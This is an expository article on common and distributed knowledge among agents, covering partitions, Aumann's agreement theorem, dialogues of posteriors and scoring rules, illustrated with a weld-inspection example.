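# Common and distributed knowledge among several agents, and when they can coordinate on truthful reports

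## States, partitions and the kinds of group knowledge

Common knowledge and distributed knowledge are two notions of what a group of agents knows. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a processor in a network or a trained program. A fact is common knowledge when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A fact is distributed knowledge when it follows from the members' combined information, even if no single member knows it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use both notions because what agents can do together often depends on what they know about one another as well as about the world.

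Suppose somebody asks several agents to report what each of them knows, and nobody can check their answers. The truth may come out only years later, or checking may cost as much as doing the work again, as when a company pays people to label pictures. To work out when all of the agents will report truthfully, we need a way to write down who knows what, including what the agents know about each other, and a precise meaning for "truthfully".

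### States, cells and knowledge

Two agents, Ann and Ben, inspect a weld. Ann brushes on a dye that reveals any crack but not its depth. Ben has a gauge that reacts only to deep cracks. The weld may be sound (state 1), have a shallow crack (state 2) or have a deep crack (state 3), with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 based on experience with such welds. The statement S, "the weld has a crack", is false at state 1 and true at states 2 and 3. The numbers and the pattern of information come from *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014), which studies payments for answers that nobody can verify. The paper's example uses three abstract states and a variable with two possible values, and the weld is added here for illustration.

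The state space is the set of all ways the world might be, as the modeller lists them, here {1, 2, 3}. The agents may not think in these terms. Exactly one state is the true one. An event is a subset of the state space, and it occurs when the true state is in that subset. S is therefore the event {2, 3}, and "the weld has no deep crack" is the event {1, 2}.

An agent's information takes the form of a partition, which divides the state space into non-overlapping sets, called cells, that together cover it. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state. Ann's cells are {1} and {2, 3}, because her dye only separates sound welds from cracked ones. Ben's cells are {1, 2} and {3}. Even when his gauge doesn't move, he learns that the true state is not 3.

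An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states before anyone looks. Ann and Ben are assumed to start from the same one, called the common prior. When an agent learns its cell, it drops every state outside the cell and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, which gives its posterior. If Ben's gauge stays still, he is left with states 1 and 2, whose prior probabilities sum to 0.75, so his posterior for S is 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.467. Ann's posterior for S can only be 0 or 1.

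| True state | Prior | S | Ann's cell | Ann's posterior for S | Ben's cell | Ben's posterior for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 0.40 | false | {1} | 0 | {1, 2} | 0.467 |
| 2 (shallow crack) | 0.35 | true | {2, 3} | 1 | {1, 2} | 0.467 |
| 3 (deep crack) | 0.25 | true | {2, 3} | 1 | {3} | 1 |

The state space, the prior and all the agents' partitions together make up the information structure. Waggoner and Chen make the usual assumption that the agents have common knowledge of this structure. So Ann knows what sort of gauge Ben carries and how it works, but she cannot see its reading.

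An agent knows an event E at a state if the agent's cell at that state lies inside E. If A(s) is Ann's cell at state s, then the set of states at which Ann knows E is K_A(E) = {s : A(s) ⊆ E}, and K_B(E) is defined the same way for Ben. Ann knows S at states 2 and 3, so K_A(S) = {2, 3}. Ben knows S only when his gauge reacts, so K_B(S) = {3}. Nobody can know a falsehood under this definition, because the true state always lies in the agent's cell. In the example, an agent knows an event exactly when the agent's posterior for it is 1, because all three states have positive prior probability.

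Everything later depends on the definition making "Ben knows S" an event itself. That event is the set of states {3}, so one can ask whether Ann knows it.

### What the group knows

An event is mutual knowledge at a state when every agent in the group knows it there. S is mutual knowledge only at state 3, the overlap of {2, 3} and {3}. Mutual knowledge is also called "everyone's knowledge" or "general knowledge", and both names appear in *Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge* (2024).

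Mutual knowledge does not require agents to know what the others know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Ann and Ben are in a similar position at state 3, where the weld has a deep crack, the dye shows it, the gauge reacts, and both of them know S. Ann does not know that Ben knows S, because her cell {2, 3} does not lie inside {3}, the set of states where he knows it. For all she can tell, the crack is shallow and Ben's gauge has not moved. Her posterior probability that he knows S is 0.25 / 0.60, or about 0.417. Ben does know that Ann knows S, because he knows there is a deep crack and her dye shows every crack. In symbols, K_A(K_B(S)) is the empty set, while K_B(K_A(S)) is {3}.

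S is common knowledge at a state if every level of shared knowledge holds there. The first level is that both agents know S, the second is that both know the first level holds, the third is that both know the second holds, and so on. The first level holds at state 3, but the second holds at no state, because Ann never knows that Ben knows S. S is therefore never common knowledge between them, even when both know it.

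The event "no deep crack" fails in the opposite direction. At state 1 Ann sees a clean weld and Ben's gauge is still, so both know that there is no deep crack, and Ann knows that Ben knows it. But Ben does not know that Ann knows it, because he cannot exclude state 2, where the dye would show a crack of unknown depth and Ann would be unsure.

Partitions make it possible to check whether an event is common knowledge without going through an endless list of levels. One partition is coarser than another, and the other is finer, if each cell of the first is a union of cells of the second. Every partition is therefore both coarser and finer than itself. The meet of several partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than every one of them. An event is common knowledge at a state exactly when the cell of the meet that contains the state lies inside the event.

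The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* describes how to find the meet by hand, by pooling all the agents' cells and merging those that overlap until none do. Ann and Ben's cells are {1}, {2, 3}, {1, 2} and {3}. The cells {2, 3} and {1, 2} share state 2, so they merge into {1, 2, 3}, which also contains {1} and {3}. The meet therefore has a single cell, the whole state space.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses chains of states to explain why merging is the right operation. Each neighbouring pair of states in a chain shares a cell of some agent's partition. At state 3, Ann considers state 2 possible, and at state 2, Ben considers state 1 possible. So at state 3, where the weld has a deep crack, Ann cannot rule out that Ben thinks the weld may be sound. Such a chain connects any two of the three states, so an event that leaves out even one state cannot be common knowledge.

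The only event that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben is the trivial one, which contains every state. It covers every fact that holds at all three states, including that Ann knows whether the weld has a crack and that a reaction from Ben's gauge means a crack. Ann and Ben therefore have common knowledge of how their instruments work, but not of anything specific to this weld.

A different pair of partitions can give a finer meet. If Ben used Ann's dye instead of his gauge, both would have the cells {1} and {2, 3}. The meet would have the same cells, so S would be common knowledge whenever it was true. Waggoner and Chen describe an intermediate case in which two people look at the same picture. If both can always tell dogs from other things, it is common knowledge whether the picture shows a dog, but if one of them cannot recognise a dachshund, it is not common knowledge whether the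 picture shows a dachshund, even if the other can.

Distributed knowledge, by contrast, combines the agents' information. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) define a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. In their example, one member knows one fact and another knows that the first fact implies a second. The weld at state 2 is such a case. Ann knows that there is a crack, and Ben knows that if there is a crack, it is shallow. Neither knows that the weld has a shallow crack, but what they know together implies it. Ann's cell {2, 3} and Ben's cell {1, 2} have only state 2 in common.

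The matching partition is the join, the coarsest partition that is finer than every agent's. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps of the agents' cells, and an event is distributed knowledge at a state when the cell of the join at that state lies inside the event. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, describe the same idea through an imaginary knower who can tell two states apart whenever any member of the group can. Ann can tell state 1 from state 2 and from state 3, and Ben can tell state 2 from state 3. Every pair is covered, so the join has the cells {1}, {2} and {3}, and Ann and Ben together know everything there is to know in the model. (Some authors order partitions the other way round and swap the words "meet" and "join", which is a trap for anyone who reads across the literature.)

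They can know it "together" without having spoken to each other. Speaking would change some of the facts. At state 2, for example, it is distributed knowledge that Ben does not know S, but this stops being true once Ann tells him about the crack.

Crescenzi (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection*, treats common and distributed knowledge as the lower and upper limits of what a group can know. Following a standard textbook, he describes common knowledge as what "any fool" knows and distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know after hearing from everybody. Halpern and Moses describe how the kinds of knowledge between these limits are related. If a fact is common knowledge, it is mutual knowledge at every level; if it is mutual knowledge, someone in the group knows it; and if someone knows it, it is distributed knowledge. The converses do not hold in general, and three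 states are enough to show this. At state 2, it is distributed knowledge that the crack is shallow, although nobody knows it. At the same state, Ann knows S but not everyone does. At state 3, everyone knows S, but it is not common knowledge. All these kinds of knowledge coincide when the agents have the same partition, as Halpern and Moses point out for processors that base their knowledge on one shared memory.

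Ann and Ben have no common knowledge about the weld, but they have distributed knowledge of everything about it.

Overlapping the agents' cells assumes that each agent draws conclusions from what they did not learn, as Ben does when his gauge stays still. Someone whose information is a partition reasons this way. Crescenzi gives a two-state example in which an agent named Bob does not. At the first state, Bob knows which state is the true one. At the second, he considers both possible, although a better reasoner would notice that he does not know it is the first and conclude that it must be the second. His colleague Carol has no information of her own but reasons perfectly. Overlapping what the two consider possible at the second state leaves both states, which suggests that the pair cannot find out the truth. Yet if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she will work out the true state and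 can tell him. When both agents have partitions, this discrepancy does not arise, and overlapping the cells gives the same result as full and honest sharing.

### Truthful reports and true ones

Waggoner and Chen use "query" to mean a question put to an agent, together with a rule that gives the correct answer for each posterior the agent might have. An agent could be asked to report its cell (which work on paying for reports usually calls its signal), the probability of S, or only whether S is more likely true or false. If Ben's gauge stays still, his correct answers to these three queries are "{1, 2}", "0.467" and "false".

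A truthful report is the correct answer to the query given the agent's own cell, so it can be false about the world. At state 2 the weld has a crack but Ben's gauge has not moved, so his truthful answer to the third query is "false", which is wrong. Ann's truthful answer at the same state is "true". Two truthful agents can therefore contradict each other, and their disagreement alone is not evidence that one of them has lied. Ben's report would be true but untruthful if he said "true" at state 2 because he wanted the weld done again, or because he had not bothered to look at his gauge.

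If Ben is always truthful, his answer to the third query is right at states 1 and 3, which have a combined probability of 0.65. If he ignored the gauge and always said "true", the answer the prior favours, he would be right with probability 0.60. The gauge therefore improves accuracy by five percentage points for someone who asks Ben alone this question. It is much more useful to someone who can combine his reading with Ann's and wants to know how deep the crack is.

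Truthfulness is a property of an agent's whole strategy, the game theory term for a plan that assigns a report to each cell the agent might be in. A strategy can also be random, with fixed probabilities for the reports in each cell. Ben cannot plan to say "false" at state 1 and "true" at state 2, because he cannot tell the two states apart. For a query with two possible answers, he has four non-random strategies, and only one is truthful.

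### Equilibrium and payment

Nobody can enforce an order for Ben to be truthful if only he can see his gauge. But the person who asks for reports, whom economists call the mechanism designer, can decide how payments depend on the reports and then consider what the agents will do if each wants as much money as possible.

The usual answer uses the concept of equilibrium. A profile, meaning one strategy for each agent, is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected payment by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Each agent calculates its expected payment from its posterior. When Ben's gauge stays still, he gives probability 0.533 to state 1 and 0.467 to state 2. His expected payment for a report is 0.533 times what it would earn him against Ann's report at state 1, plus 0.467 times what it would earn him against her report at state 2. In an equilibrium, no other report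 would give him a higher expected payment, and the same holds for his other cell and for both of Ann's. An equilibrium is truthful if every agent uses the truthful strategy.

An equilibrium is strict if every agent would lose by changing strategy alone. Suppose the designer pays Ann and Ben a flat fee whatever they say. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, since neither can gain by doing anything else, but it is not strict, since neither would lose by writing "true" on every form. Waggoner and Chen insist on strict equilibria for this reason. Ticking the first box every time on a multiple-choice questionnaire is less work than thinking about the answers, so if both pay the same, the designer has no reason to expect agents to think.

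Showing that an outcome is an equilibrium is not enough to predict it, because a game can have several equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people who have lost each other in a department store with four floors will meet if they search the same floor. For each floor, both going there is a strict equilibrium, because whoever goes elsewhere alone misses the other. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the four they will choose. A payment scheme with a truthful equilibrium may also have other equilibria, including some in which the reports are worthless.

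When somebody will eventually learn the truth, the designer has a simpler tool, which needs no second agent. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states their real belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected payment. The best-known example uses squares. Let r be the reported probability of S, and let x be 1 if S turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The forecaster receives

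1 − (r − x)².

Let p be the forecaster's real belief. With probability p the payment is 1 − (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p it is 1 − r². The average of the two, weighted by those probabilities, simplifies to

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster controls only r, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when r = p and otherwise lowers the expected payment by the square of the distance between the report and the belief, so honesty is the unique best policy. When Ben's gauge stays still, p is 0.467 and the honest report earns him 0.751 on average. Repeating the prior of 0.60 would earn him 0.733, a confident "no crack" (r = 0) would earn 0.533, and a confident "crack" (r = 1) would earn 0.467.

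Squaring the distance matters here. If the payment were 1 minus the unsquared distance between r and x, Ben's expected payment would be about 0.533 − 0.067r, which is highest at r = 0, so he would report that a crack is impossible while believing it nearly as likely as not. A payment that falls steadily as the error grows can still lead a forecaster to report something other than his belief.

But both formulas depend on x, so someone has to cut the weld open before Ben can be paid. If nobody ever does, the designer has only the reports to use. Ben's payment must then depend on what Ann reports, and his best report depends on what he expects her to report at each state he cannot exclude.

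## 1962 to 1976: common knowledge defined and the agreement theorem

The idea of describing what Ben knows by the states he cannot exclude comes from philosophy. G. H. von Wright began the modern formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its lasting interpretation in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a simplified version, in which an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. Economists call these worlds states. A modeller starts by listing the possibilities the agent has left open and derives from them what the agent knows, so the definition is not circular in use, though its wording suggests it is. Replacing "every possible world compatible with what the agent knows" with "every state in the agent's cell" gives the rule that produced K_A and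 K_B for the weld.

Arló-Costa points out in *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of Vincent Hendricks's book of that title, that Hintikka himself used sets of sentences that describe a situation only in part, rather than partitions, and that one situation could be possible from another without the reverse being true. Hintikka argued that what a person knows never rules out a situation in which they know more, but in that situation they might rule out the one they are actually in. Crescenzi's Bob, who recognises one state but considers both possible in the other, fits this description.

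A partition rules out such one-way cases. If Ben cannot exclude state 2 when the true state is 1, he cannot exclude state 1 when the true state is 2. A partition also implies that an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. This is reasonable for Ben, who can see that his gauge has not moved, but it is a strong assumption about someone who has never thought about the question.

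### Lewis and the public basis

David Lewis came to group knowledge by asking what a convention is. In *Convention* (1969), he considered coordination problems that people face repeatedly, such as which words to use for which things. For Lewis, a convention is a strict equilibrium that people follow in such a problem because they have common knowledge that they all prefer to follow it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the couple in the department store to explain why Lewis required common knowledge for a convention. If both happen to go to the second floor without thinking, they are lucky but aren't following a convention. Suppose instead that each expects the other to go there like an automaton. Each then has a good reason to go, but it rests on a false belief about the other. If they correct that belief, the mistake can reappear one level up, where each wrongly thinks that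 the other takes them for an automaton. Lewis wanted to exclude the mistake at every level.

No finite mind can work through endlessly many levels, and Lewis did not ask anyone to. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, sets out his definition. Something is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs holds, which Lewis called a basis, such that

- everyone in the group has reason to believe that the basis holds;
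- the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds;
- the basis indicates to everyone the thing in question.

A basis indicates a proposition to a person if having reason to believe that the basis holds would itself give that person reason to believe the proposition.

Suppose Ann, standing next to Ben, says aloud that her dye shows a crack. Both have reason to believe that she said it, and her saying it indicates to each of them that both heard it and that there is a crack. So both have reason to believe S. Ben also has reason to believe that Ann has reason to believe the announcement took place. If he has reason to think that she draws the same conclusions from it as he does, he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe S. Applying the same step to this conclusion gives the next level. The announcement supports any number of such steps, whether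 or not Ann and Ben take them.

The argument depends heavily on Ann and Ben drawing the same conclusions. Lewis assumed that the members of the group have reason to believe they share standards of reasoning and background information. Vromen finds a gap here because Lewis never derived the step from one level to the next from his definition of "indicates", so the step has to be an extra axiom. Cubitt and Sugden (2003) replaced it with two axioms that they could defend separately. Vromen objects that their version does not allow a person to have reasons to believe two contradictory things, and proposes a logic in which people reason about the reasons themselves.

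Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", because a proposition can have a basis in his sense and still be false. If somebody filled Ann's bottle with the wrong dye, her honest announcement could give both her and Ben reason to believe there is a crack when there is none. This cannot happen in the partition model, where nobody can know a falsehood. Otherwise the two accounts fit together well. If Ann and Ben both know that she will read out her result, crack or no crack, then afterwards Ben can tell all three states apart. Ann's cells are still {1} and {2, 3}, so these are also the cells of the meet. When there is a crack, the cell {2, 3} serves as the basis, and S is common knowledge.

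### Why the meet and the endless hierarchy agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined common knowledge by the meet and showed that this definition is equivalent to the infinite list of levels. He often gets credit for the first finite definition, but Friedell's work of 1967 to 1969 came before both his and Lewis's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A state t is reachable from a state s if a chain of states leads from s to t, with each step inside one of Ann's or Ben's cells. Ann knows E at s if E contains her whole cell at s, which is every state one step away through her partition. She knows that Ben knows E if E also contains Ben's whole cell at each state in her cell, which covers every state reached by a step through Ann's partition and then one through Ben's. Each further "knows that" adds one step to the chains. The whole hierarchy therefore holds at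 s exactly when E contains every state reachable from s.

It remains to show that R(s), the set of states reachable from s, is the cell of the meet at s. Chains can run in either direction and join end to end, so any two of these sets are either identical or disjoint, and together the sets form a partition. If R(s) contains a state, it also contains Ann's and Ben's cells at that state, so this partition is coarser than both of theirs. Any other partition coarser than both must keep each of their cells whole, so it cannot separate two neighbours in a chain, or the chain's two ends. The partition into reachable sets is therefore the finest partition coarser than both, which is the definition of the meet. On either definition, an event is common knowledge at s exactly when no chain leads from s to a state outside the event.

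Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, work backwards from the end of such a chain. For the weld, this means starting at state 1, where S is false, then moving to state 2, where Ben does not know S, and then to state 3, where Ann does not know that Ben knows S. The chain has two steps, so the hierarchy for S fails at its second level. If the shortest chain out of an event had ten steps, nine levels of mutual knowledge would hold and the tenth would fail.

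In a model with n states, the shortest chain between two states has at most n − 1 steps. So if the first n − 1 levels of mutual knowledge hold, all higher levels hold too. With three states, it is enough to check two levels.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann used this definition to prove a theorem. Suppose two agents have the same prior, and at some state it is common knowledge that one assigns an event E the posterior q₁ and the other assigns it q₂. Then q₁ = q₂. In his words, "people with the same priors cannot agree to disagree". He published it "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

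Let p be the common prior, which gives every cell a positive probability, and let P be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

1. Since it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for E is q₁, her posterior is q₁ at every state in P.
2. P is a union of Ann's cells P₁, P₂ and so on, which do not overlap. Her posterior in each cell is p(E ∩ Pⱼ) / p(Pⱼ), so p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ p(Pⱼ).
3. Adding these equations over all her cells in P gives p(E ∩ P) = q₁ p(P). So q₁ is p(E ∩ P) / p(P), the probability of E given P.
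4. The same steps with Ben's cells give q₂ = p(E ∩ P) / p(P), which is the same number.

The average of an agent's posteriors over the cells in P, weighted by the cells' probabilities, always equals the probability of E given P. If the posteriors are all equal, each equals that average. In the weld example, Ann's posteriors for S are 0 and 1, with weights 0.40 and 0.60, and Ben's are 0.467 and 1, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. Each agent's posteriors average 0.60. But neither agent's posterior is constant across the meet's one cell, so the theorem does not apply, and at state 1 Ann's posterior can be 0 and Ben's 0.467 without contradiction.

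*Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) illustrates the theorem with two firms, each of which knows only whether it is itself profitable. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that both are profitable, 0.3 that both are losing money, and 0.2 for each of the two mixed cases. Let E be the event that the firms are in the same situation. A profitable firm gives E the probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and so does a losing one. Both posteriors are 0.6 at every state, so they are common knowledge and, as the theorem requires, equal. But the firms would know whether E is true if they compared their books, so agents can have common knowledge of the same estimate even when their combined information would change it.

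### What fails without each assumption

Step 1 requires common knowledge, and mutual knowledge is not enough. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Agent 1 has the cells {α, β} and {γ, δ}, agent 2 has {α, β, γ} and {δ}, and the event is {α, δ}. At α, agent 1's posterior is 1/2 and agent 2's is 1/3. Agent 2 knows agent 1's posterior because it is 1/2 in every state. Agent 1 knows that the true state is α or β, and agent 2's posterior is 1/3 in both. Their disagreement is therefore mutual knowledge, but it is not common knowledge, because agent 2 cannot exclude γ, where agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1.

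The proof uses the partitions at steps 2 and 3, where the sum counts each state once. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and an agent considers {1, 2} possible at states 1 and 2, but {2, 3} possible at state 3. At every state, this agent gives the event {2} probability 1/2, while someone with no information gives it 1/3. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge, yet they differ. State 2 lies in both {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so the sum counts it twice. Later work showed that the theorem doesn't strictly need full partitions. Aumann also assumes that the agents have common knowledge of each other's partitions. He argues that this assumption loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how information reaches each agent, but the modeller must then supply that description.

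Without the common prior, steps 3 and 4 produce two different ratios. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben inspects the weld, Ann starts with a probability of 0.60 for a crack and Ben with 0.30, and these probabilities are common knowledge between them. The theorem does not rule out this disagreement, because their priors differ.

The common prior is the theorem's most disputed assumption. Aumann took it from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann saw that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. He did not think this settled the matter, because such people may suspect each other of biases like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this kind of explanation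 rather ad hoc in some cases, but also notes that the usual argument for the common prior comes close to restating Harsanyi's view.

### Disagreement between reports

Two honest reports can differ, as Ann's and Ben's do at state 1, but hearing each other's numbers gives them new information. In Aumann's illustration, two people start with the same uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses it once. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, both move to 1/2.

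The case is different when Ann and Ben openly continue to disagree. Suppose the dye has run out, so they look at the gauge together, and it does not move. It is now common knowledge between them that the weld has no deep crack. Ann says the probability of a crack is 0.467, Ben says 0.30, and neither changes their number after hearing the other's. This cannot happen if they have a common prior, update correctly and report honestly, so at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

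The two numbers do not show which one. Ben may have started from different probabilities for the three states, for example 0.525, 0.225 and 0.25, which give 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30 when the gauge stays still. Or he may share Ann's prior but give the still gauge too much weight. He may also believe 0.467 and say 0.30 because he does not want to redo the weld. This last case does not contradict the theorem, which concerns what the agents believe, because only their words are common knowledge. Aumann describes posteriors as common knowledge when the two people tell each other their posteriors "and trust each other". A designer who wants to find out whether Ben is lying cannot assume that trust, and unless the designer knows the right prior, there is no more reason to trust Ann's number than Ben's.

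Matching reports prove even less. If Ann and Ben write 0.60 on every form without looking at anything, they will never disagree.

### When agents can commonly know that they agree

Equal posteriors need not be common knowledge either. At state 3, Ann's and Ben's posteriors are equal but not common knowledge. Lehrer and Samet take the agents' partitions as fixed and ask when some common prior would allow the agents to have common knowledge of a shared posterior strictly between 0 and 1.

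In the two-firm example, suppose the event is now that firm 1 is losing money and firm 2 is profitable. The meet has only one cell, so a posterior can be common knowledge only if it is the same at all four states. When firm 1 is profitable, it knows the event is false and gives it probability 0, whatever the prior. The only posterior that could be common knowledge is therefore 0.

Lehrer and Samet call an agent ignorant of an event if it does not know whether the event has occurred. A shared posterior between 0 and 1 can be common knowledge only if it is also common knowledge that both agents are ignorant of the event. When the partitions have finitely many cells and states, this condition is also sufficient, in that some common prior then produces such a posterior.

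When the state space is infinite, common knowledge that both agents are ignorant of an event is not enough. Suppose each firm's profit can be any whole number, positive or negative, each firm knows only its own, and the event is that firm 2 earns more. It is common knowledge that neither firm can tell whether the event holds, yet no common prior gives them common knowledge of a shared posterior between 0 and 1. Lehrer and Samet's general condition is that there must be a non-empty finite set of states where it is common knowledge that both agents are ignorant, and where this remains so after the set itself becomes common knowledge. No finite set meets this condition in the example. Let m be firm 1's highest profit in the set. For firm 1 to be ignorant when it earns m, the set must include a state where it earns m and firm 2 earns more. But in that state firm 2, once told the set, knows that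 it earns more than firm 1. The event that the two profits are equal meets the condition, and a prior that gives probability 1/4 to each combination of the profits 0 and 1 makes both posteriors 1/2.

Ann and Ben fail the test for every event. At state 1, Ann's cell is {1}, so she knows everything about the weld. The meet has only one cell, which includes state 1, so it is never common knowledge that both are ignorant of an event. As long as each keeps their reading private, they cannot have common knowledge of a shared estimate between 0 and 1, for S or anything else about the weld, whatever their common prior.

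## From 1982: what an honest exchange of opinions brings out

Ann and Ben can share more if they tell each other their estimates. In *We Cannot Disagree Forever* (1982), the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis considered two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their posteriors for an event, without giving reasons. They proved that when the state space is finite, the announcements stop changing after finitely many turns, and the agents then agree.

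Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, describe each turn. Ann announces her posterior. Ben knows her partition, so he can work out what she would have announced at each state. He drops from his cell every state where she would have announced something else. He then announces his posterior given the reduced cell, and Ann uses it to reduce hers.

Aumann's example has four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Agent 1's information cells are {α, β} and {γ, δ}, agent 2's are {α, β, γ} and {δ}, and the event is {α, δ}. When the true state is α, the exchange of opinions takes several turns.

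| Turn | Speaker | Announcement | Where the speaker would have said something else | States still open to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 1 | 1/2 | nowhere | α, β, γ, δ |
| 2 | agent 2 | 1/3 | at δ (would have said 1) | α, β, γ |
| 3 | agent 1 | 1/2 | at γ (would have said 0) | α, β |
| 4 | agent 2 | 1/2 | nowhere | α, β |

Agent 1 says 1/2 twice, but agent 2 learns something only from the second announcement. If the state were γ, agent 1 would have switched to 0 after hearing "1/3", so agent 2 can rule out γ when agent 1 repeats 1/2.

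In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) gives a short argument for why the exchange must end. While the two agents still disagree, some announcement must split a cell of the listener's partition. Cells never merge, because the agents forget nothing, and a partition of n states can split at most n − 1 times. Once the splitting stops, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by the agreement theorem.

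What the agents learn can depend on who speaks first. Suppose Ann and Ben discuss S, "the weld has a crack", at state 2, where the crack is shallow. If Ben begins, he says 0.467, so Ann realises that his gauge has not moved and that the crack is shallow. She says 1, and then Ben also knows that the crack is shallow. If Ann begins, she says 1, and Ben works out that the crack is shallow. He also says 1, but he would have said the same if the crack were deep, so Ann never learns the depth.

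### What a transcript can prove

The agents may take many rounds to agree, and their opinions may change in unexpected ways. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two agents repeat different numbers for n rounds, until the second suddenly adopts the first's number. In another of their examples, both agents say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4, so the exchange is not always over when the agents announce the same number.

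Their 2023 theorem goes further and shows that any finite list of alternating opinions could be the start of an honest exchange between two rational agents with a common prior. The only exception is that if one agent announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once.

The proof works backwards from the end of the list. Suppose we already have a state space and partitions that produce every opinion after the first one, b. We add one state inside the event and one outside it to each of the first speaker's cells, with probabilities that make the speaker's posterior b in every cell, so the opening announcement conveys nothing. The second speaker gets two new cells, one for the added states inside the event, where she would announce 1, and one for those outside it, where she would announce 0. If she announces anything in between, the added states are ruled out, and the rest of the conversation runs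 as before.

So someone who has only the transcript can almost never show that either agent lied, but a designer who also knows the information structure sometimes can. For example, if Ben opens a discussion of S with 0.30, he is not reporting honestly, because his only possible posteriors are 0.467 and 1.

Aaronson suggests another sign of honest disagreement: nobody should be able to predict which way it will move. An agent's expectation of its own next opinion always equals its current opinion, since otherwise it would already have changed its mind. Aaronson says that its expectation of the other agent's next opinion also equals its own current opinion, but this needs a further condition. In the table, agent 1's opinion is 1/2, yet it knows that agent 2 will reply 1/3. The claim holds if the listener can work out everything the speaker knows from the announcement.

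### Agreement without pooling

Suppose a welded joint holds only if the rod and the steel plate are made of the same alloy, and each is made of either A or B. Ann can identify the rod's alloy and Ben the plate's. The four equally likely states are 1 (both A), 2 (rod A, plate B), 3 (rod B, plate A) and 4 (both B). Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The event E that the alloys match is {1, 4}.

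Ann and Ben each give E probability 1/2, whatever they see. These probabilities are the same at every state, so they are common knowledge before anyone speaks, and announcing them splits no cell of either partition. The join of the two partitions separates all four states, so Ann and Ben together know whether the alloys match, but neither can find out from honest announcements of "1/2", however often they repeat them.

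The example is from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's 1982 paper, with the alloys added here. Distributed knowledge can stay distributed after agents exchange honest posteriors, because a posterior is a single number and may be the same for very different observations. If Ann instead gave her probability that both parts are alloy A, she would say 1/2 if her rod were alloy A and 0 if it were alloy B. Ben would then know which rod she had, and so whether the parts match.

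Pooling also fails here because the prior is evenly balanced. If the four states have probabilities 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.27, Ann's posterior for E is 0.52 with rod A and 0.54 with rod B, so Ben can tell from her announcement which rod she has. But if she rounded to tenths, she would announce 0.5 in both cases, and he could not tell.

### Paying traders to pool what they know

So far we have assumed that the agents are honest. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, studies what agents reveal when they choose their announcements for profit. One of his two models uses Robin Hanson's market scoring rule. The market maker publishes an opening forecast, and the traders take turns replacing the current forecast with their own. Once the truth is known, traders receive the score of each forecast they made minus the score of the one it replaced,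 under a strictly proper scoring rule.

In S at state 1, the weld is sound. Suppose the opening forecast is 0.60 and forecasts are scored by the squared-error rule. Ben moves the forecast to 0.467, which raises the score from 0.64 to 0.782, and he earns the difference, 0.142. Ann moves it to 0 and earns the remaining 0.218. However many traders take part, the total payout is the final score minus the opening score.

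Traders who think only about the next payment announce their real posteriors, so the market reproduces the 1982 exchange. But one who will trade again may earn more by withholding information, or by misleading the others and correcting the forecast later.

Ostrovsky's condition for pooling concerns the security, the contract whose value X the traders forecast. For an event, X is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The security is non-separable if there are a prior P and a number v such that

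- X differs from v in at least one state to which P gives positive probability;
- in every state to which P gives positive probability, every trader's expected value of X is v.

Otherwise it is separable. E is non-separable, with the uniform prior as P and v = 1/2. The event "the weld has a shallow crack", which is {2} in the three-state example, is separable. If P gives state 1 or state 3 positive probability, v must be 0, because Ann knows in state 1 that the event is false, and Ben knows it in state 3. State 2 must then have probability zero, since Ann's expectation there would otherwise be above 0. If P gives both state 1 and state 3 probability zero, only state 2 remains, and X equals v there.

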